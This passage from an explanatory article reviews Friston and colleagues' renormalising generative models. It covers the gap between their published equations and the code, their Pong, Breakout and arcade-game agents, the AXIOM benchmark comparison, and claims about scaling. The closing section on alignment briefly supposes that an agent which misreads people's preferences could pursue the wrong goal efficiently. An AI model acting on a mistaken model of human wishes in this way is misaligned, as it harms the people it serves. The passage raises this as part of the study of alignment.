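The jazz model received further segments of music after its structure was built, and learned from them that the last bar could lead back either to the beginning or to about the middle. It could therefore keep playing indefinitely, but only bars it had stored. (The main text gives the recording's length as two minutes, but 16 bars of 2.24 seconds come to 36 seconds, the length given in the caption.)

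In the Lorenz example, the model goes furthest beyond its training material. It built its events from the first 512 frames and learned from the next 512 how likely each event was to lead to another. After a prompt of 128 frames, it generated motion that did not come from the equations. Friston and colleagues call this motion plausible from its appearance. They do not measure, for example, whether the ball switches between the two lobes of its usual path as often as it would under the equations.

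### The equations and the code

Checking these results has meant working from a compact set of equations and MATLAB code in SPM, a large package best known for analysing brain scans. In August 2026, Zaghw and colleagues published full derivations and a Python translation of the relevant code. They ran both versions with the same inputs and random choices, then compared the intermediate and final results, mostly to a tolerance of one part in ten million.

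The translation passed these tests on three demonstrations. The paper describes two of them, a simulated drone that watches a moving object and a game similar to Pong. In the game, the Python version's own grouping step matched only 51 of the original's 58 groups, although the agent behaved the same way. Neither demonstration repeats the digit test, so they do not show which images the 95.1% refers to.

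Zaghw and colleagues also found that the original code only approximates the published equations. In the equations, later observations can change the agent's beliefs about earlier moments. The code instead uses forward filtering, which predicts each moment from the one before and corrects the prediction with the current observation. It can optionally go back over the sequence afterwards. A footnote in *From pixels to planning* mentions this simplification.

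The code also differs from the published equations in how it handles uncertainty about its tables. The equations average the logarithms of all the probabilities a table entry might have, whereas the code takes the logarithm of the average probability. The two results nearly agree when counts are large but can differ widely when counts are small. In the one-pixel example from the previous section, a state had counts of 1.0625 for black and 0.0625 for white. The code's method gives white a log probability of −2.9, and the equations give −16.1. The digit model used the same starting count of 1/16, so the choice of method could make a large difference for patterns it had rarely or never seen.

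The program that builds the structure also assigns each moment to exactly one state and passes that choice to the next level up as if it were certain, even when the evidence is ambiguous. The equations would allow it to pass probabilities instead.

This program only groups variables, lists the distinct patterns and counts the transitions. It never carries out the model comparison in the published equations, which is the most important difference for the theory. The digit, video and sound results therefore support this way of recording data, but they are not evidence that comparing models by free energy discovers good structures.

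Friston and Da Costa co-authored the reconstruction, so it is not an independent check. Zaghw and colleagues state that matching the original code does not validate the framework, because the translation reproduces the original's approximations. They leave comparisons with other methods on standard benchmarks for later work.

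## Agents that play simple games, and the claim to scale

An RGM that has stored a recording can predict what comes next in it. In the last experiments of *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues use this ability to produce behaviour by controlling what the model stores. If it has stored only sequences that lead to a reward, an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions will collect rewards.

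### From prediction to action

Training begins with random play. The modellers keep only the stretches that run from one hit to the next without a miss, and join them into one sequence. They use reward only to select these frames. Fast structure learning then builds an RGM from the sequence. Each top-level state is an event lasting several frames, and the paths record which events have followed which.

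Several events can often follow the present one, and some lead to the next hit sooner than others. The agent chooses between them by *inductive inference*, which means planning by working backwards from a goal state to find which present states can still reach it. Let $r_0(s)$ be 1 if event $s$ contains a hit and 0 otherwise. Then

$$r_{n+1}(s) = \max_{s'\,:\,s\to s'} r_n(s')$$

where the maximum runs over all the events $s'$ that can follow $s$. So $r_n(s)$ is 1 if some route from $s$ reaches a hit in $n$ steps.

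Suppose event A can lead to B or C, and a hit is two steps from A through B but three through C. The agent rules out C and heads for B. The calculation uses only yes-or-no values, so it takes little compute even over long horizons, but it requires near certainty about which events can follow which.

Once the agent has settled on B, it expects B to happen. Each level passes this expectation down to the one below, until it becomes a prediction of the next few frames, including the position of the paddle. The agent then makes whichever move best fulfils that prediction. The model does not represent the move itself. Friston and colleagues liken this to a theory of muscle control in which the brain predicts where a limb will be and reflexes bring it there.

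In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, these are usually the weights of a neural network that maps what the agent sees to an action. When rewards are rare, the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions deserve the credit. The RGM agent avoids this problem because it stores successful stretches whole, including any pointless moves in them. Friston and colleagues call their approach "simpler and more efficient".

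The method works only if random play succeeds often enough to supply complete stretches from one reward to the next. A paddle moving at random will return some balls, but random moves would almost never lead through a long maze, so the agent would have nothing to store.

### Pong and Breakout

In Pong, a paddle has to return a ball that bounces inside a box. Friston and colleagues used a 12 by 9 grid, in which each square contained the ball, one of the three parts of the paddle, or background. They kept 1,024 of the 21,280 frames of random play. Building the model took about 18 seconds on a personal computer.

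The 1,024 frames made up 256 events of four frames each. Of these events, 233 were distinct, so the model stored nearly all of its input. Up to three different events could follow any one event. From all but the last few events, a hit was at most six events away according to the journal version, or 16 according to the 2024 preprint.

The agent then played for 512 frames and never missed the ball in the run shown. Friston and colleagues had made its moves slightly random and added small counts to its tables, so that it still had something to learn. Its ELBO rose for about 400 frames as its predictions became more confident.

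In Friston and colleagues' simplified Breakout, the ball removes a row of targets whenever it hits one of them. Hitting a golden target in the last row resets the game. After a reset or a miss, the ball reappears at a random position near the centre. They doubled the training sequence to 2,048 frames. The agent occasionally missed, partly because the paddle did not always move as predicted. After a miss, it waited until it recognised an event that led to a reward, and then resumed normal play.

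This waiting illustrates the brittleness that Friston and colleagues concede. They compare the agent to someone who has learned to ride a bicycle from a standing start and has to return to that position after a fall. The agent has no plan for situations that never occurred between two hits in training.

Both games ran in the authors' own software, which moved everything from square to square. These versions are much simpler than the Atari originals, where an agent has to find the ball and paddle on a screen of many thousands of pixels.

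### Building an agent from partial successes

The Pong agent needed examples of complete success. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues remove this requirement by letting the agent piece together fragments of different games.

Their arcade game uses another 12 by 9 grid. Hitting any target removes its whole row, but only the central targets earn a reward. A moving paddle passes its sideways motion to the ball. Bombs fall at intervals, and one that lands on the paddle counts as a loss for the agent unless the ball is shielding the paddle. The game has 69,984 possible states and 258,552 allowed transitions between them.

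Besides the 108 squares, the agent has separate channels for reward, punishment and the paddle's position. In the first of three learning phases, the program processes 10,000 frames of random play and groups the observations that tend to change together. It then keeps the grouping but empties the tables.

In the second phase, the program fills the tables from random games of 100 frames, using only games that include at least one reward. After each game it deletes every transition into a punished state. It also deletes any state that has no path to or from a reward within 32 transitions. A fragment that leads to a reward in one game can therefore join a fragment that leads away from a reward in another.

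The second phase ends when the model contains 64 rewarded states that can all reach one another. This took about 170 games. By then the model had more than 2,000 states, and removing dead ends reduced them to 986.

In the third phase, the agent plays for itself and keeps learning. In each of 50 games of 200 frames, it earned the maximum of 11 rewards and suffered no losses. Because it already played perfectly in the first game, this phase mainly made its predictions more confident and added about 50 states.

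This result is stronger than the one for Pong. The agent can use routes that it never saw from start to finish, handles punishments as well as rewards, and does not assume that neighbouring pixels belong together. Friston and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 transitions, or 0.4% of those allowed, are enough for expert play.

However, Friston and colleagues chose when to stop the second phase by trial and error. When they stopped after linking 32 rewarded states instead of 64, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames. It recovered but went on making occasional mistakes. They acknowledge that one has to try different amounts of training until the agent plays well enough, and that the right amount depends on the game.

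### Counting the data

In 2024, Friston and colleagues wrote that the greater sample efficiency of their methods should be self-evident, but for Pong it depends on which frames one counts. The model learned from 1,024 frames, but the program had to generate and check 21,280 to find them, or about 21 for every one it kept. A reinforcement learner's total includes every frame it plays, even those from failed attempts.

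The game is also small, with about 10,000 configurations if we allow 108 positions for the ball, eight directions of travel and 12 positions for the paddle. Random play therefore lasted about twice as long as it would take to show each configuration once.

The later arcade agent does better by this measure. It saw 10,000 frames in the first phase and about 17,000 in the second, a total less than half the number of states in the game. The true total is higher, because Friston and colleagues do not count the random games that contained no reward and so never reached the model.

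Friston and colleagues also write in their 2023 paper that their experiments used an order of magnitude fewer training examples than conventional machine learning typically does. Their digit model, which performed worse than deep learning, used about a third of the 60,000 images in the standard MNIST training set.

Parr and his co-authors offer no benchmarks in the 2024 paper, but they do count hits and misses. They could also have counted a reinforcement learner's hits over 21,280 frames of the same game, even if the two agents were trying to maximise different things.

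### AXIOM against deep reinforcement learning

The closest thing to such a comparison involves a different agent. *AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele, Alexander Tschantz and other researchers associated with VERSES, describes an agent that also grows its own model without neural networks or backpropagation. Parr is not a co-author.

An RGM treats a ball in a new square as a new pattern, whereas AXIOM represents the ball as an object with a continuous position, colour and size. AXIOM describes movement with simple rules, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share. A rule learned from a ball falling on the left of the screen can therefore be used to predict that a ball will fall on the right. Another part of the model uses the agent's action and the nearest other object to predict which rule will apply next and whether a reward will follow.

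AXIOM adds a component when none of its existing ones explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames it tries to merge components, and keeps a merge if it lowers expected free energy. Merging can turn separate records of a ball hitting the bottom of the screen into a general rule that this loses points. An RGM built by fast structure learning has no comparable way to generalise across positions.

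Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple games they designed, allowing each agent 10,000 steps per game. They compared it with BBF, which learns the value of actions directly, and DreamerV3, which first learns a model of the world. Both are deep reinforcement learners known for needing little data. The table gives the total reward averaged over ten runs. The last column shows AXIOM without the term that rewards it for gaining information.

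| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

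In the results Heins and colleagues report, AXIOM led in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt, and tied for first in two. It came last in the other two, Cross and Drive, although they write that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game.

The last column is awkward for active inference, because seeking information is supposed to be one of its main advantages. When the researchers removed the information-seeking term, the agent's average score rose in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity draws the agent towards informative situations that carry penalties. Kandemir and Çelikok similarly found that curiosity can lead an agent to a worse action.

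Merging helped much more. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. This suggests that AXIOM's advantage depends heavily on generalising from single events.

Doing without backpropagation sped up AXIOM's model updates, but BBF was still faster overall. AXIOM's updates took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM also spent between 252 and 534 milliseconds per step on planning, which BBF does not do. DreamerV3 was the slowest, taking more than a second per step in total.

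The games also suit AXIOM. Their objects are single-coloured, move smoothly and seldom interact, as AXIOM's design assumes. Heins and colleagues concede that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they leave Atari and Minecraft for future work. They also report that the rival agents that seemed to play some games at random improve at those games with more than 10,000 steps.

AXIOM therefore supports the broader idea that an agent can grow a useful model quickly without gradients, at least when its designers know what kind of world it will face. It provides little evidence about RGMs, because it uses objects and shared rules of motion instead of stored patterns.

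### A universal model and disposable agents

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues call their layered model a "universal generative model" because its format can describe any agent in any environment. This claim is about what the tables can represent. It doesn't establish that an agent can learn the right numbers from a realistic amount of experience, and the arcade-game paper gives reasons to doubt that.

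A model that does not represent distance cannot infer an unseen movement from similar ones. Friston and colleagues list the need to see all the allowed transitions as a limitation, although their agent managed with a fraction of them. The number of joint arrangements also multiplies with each added object. Two objects that can each occupy any of 108 squares have 11,664 joint arrangements, and four have about 136 million. Friston and colleagues say that these numbers limited the tables needed to run their game and that the learning method could handle larger problems, but they have not yet shown this.

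They also consider it "highly unlikely" that this form of learning could master chess. Their method looks for cycles that take the agent from one reward to the next indefinitely, whereas a chess game ends at checkmate.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of scale than the games the RGM agents played, because an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each unfamiliar game for itself. Each RGM agent learned one small game with a designated reward signal.

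In 2023, Friston and colleagues made a more modest proposal for "single use or disposable" AI. A person could build a small model in minutes, use it for one problem and throw it away, instead of training one large network for every plausible use. They compare this to solving a crossword that one has never seen before and will never see again.

The 18 seconds of learning in Pong make the idea plausible for small problems that a simulator can replay with little computation, but they exclude the random play and the work of dividing the screen into squares and deciding what counts as a reward. For the arcade game, someone also had to discover how much training was enough. The crossword comparison also counts against the idea, because a person can solve a new puzzle quickly by using a vocabulary built up over years, while a disposable agent starts with almost nothing.

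### Readable states and alignment

In the 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues also list explainability among the advantages of discrete models. They say it is "assured" when discrete states and paths have meanings that people can understand. The learning procedure does not supply these meanings, so explainability depends largely on whether people can interpret what the model has learned. In the experiment with moving shapes, a person can easily label one factor "horizontal position", but nobody has named the arcade agent's top-level states, of which there are about 1,000.

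A person can still trace each of those states to the frames it predicts, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. The agent's plan can also be read as a list of the events it expects on the way to a reward. But making the model smaller can make it harder to interpret. In a last step, Friston and colleagues merged states that had the same consequences for reward, punishment and the paddle, which left about 700. Many of these stand for more than one possible arrangement of the screen, and the agent became uncertain more often, although it still avoided losses.

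None of the game experiments tests whether readable states make an agent safer. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), by Lancelot Da Costa, Tomáš Gavenčiak and colleagues, addresses alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human wishes and interests. Friston is a co-author, but Parr is not. The paper proposes that agents should learn models of other agents, including those agents' beliefs and preferences. As an illustration, it sketches a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which an agent acts cautiously to avoid making others worse off.

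The proposal is a research programme that depends on a harder kind of structure learning than the games require. The arcade agent receives its rewards and punishments through dedicated channels, but the kind of agent that Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues describe would have to infer people's preferences from what they do. A mistake in its model of those preferences could lead it to pursue the wrong goal efficiently.
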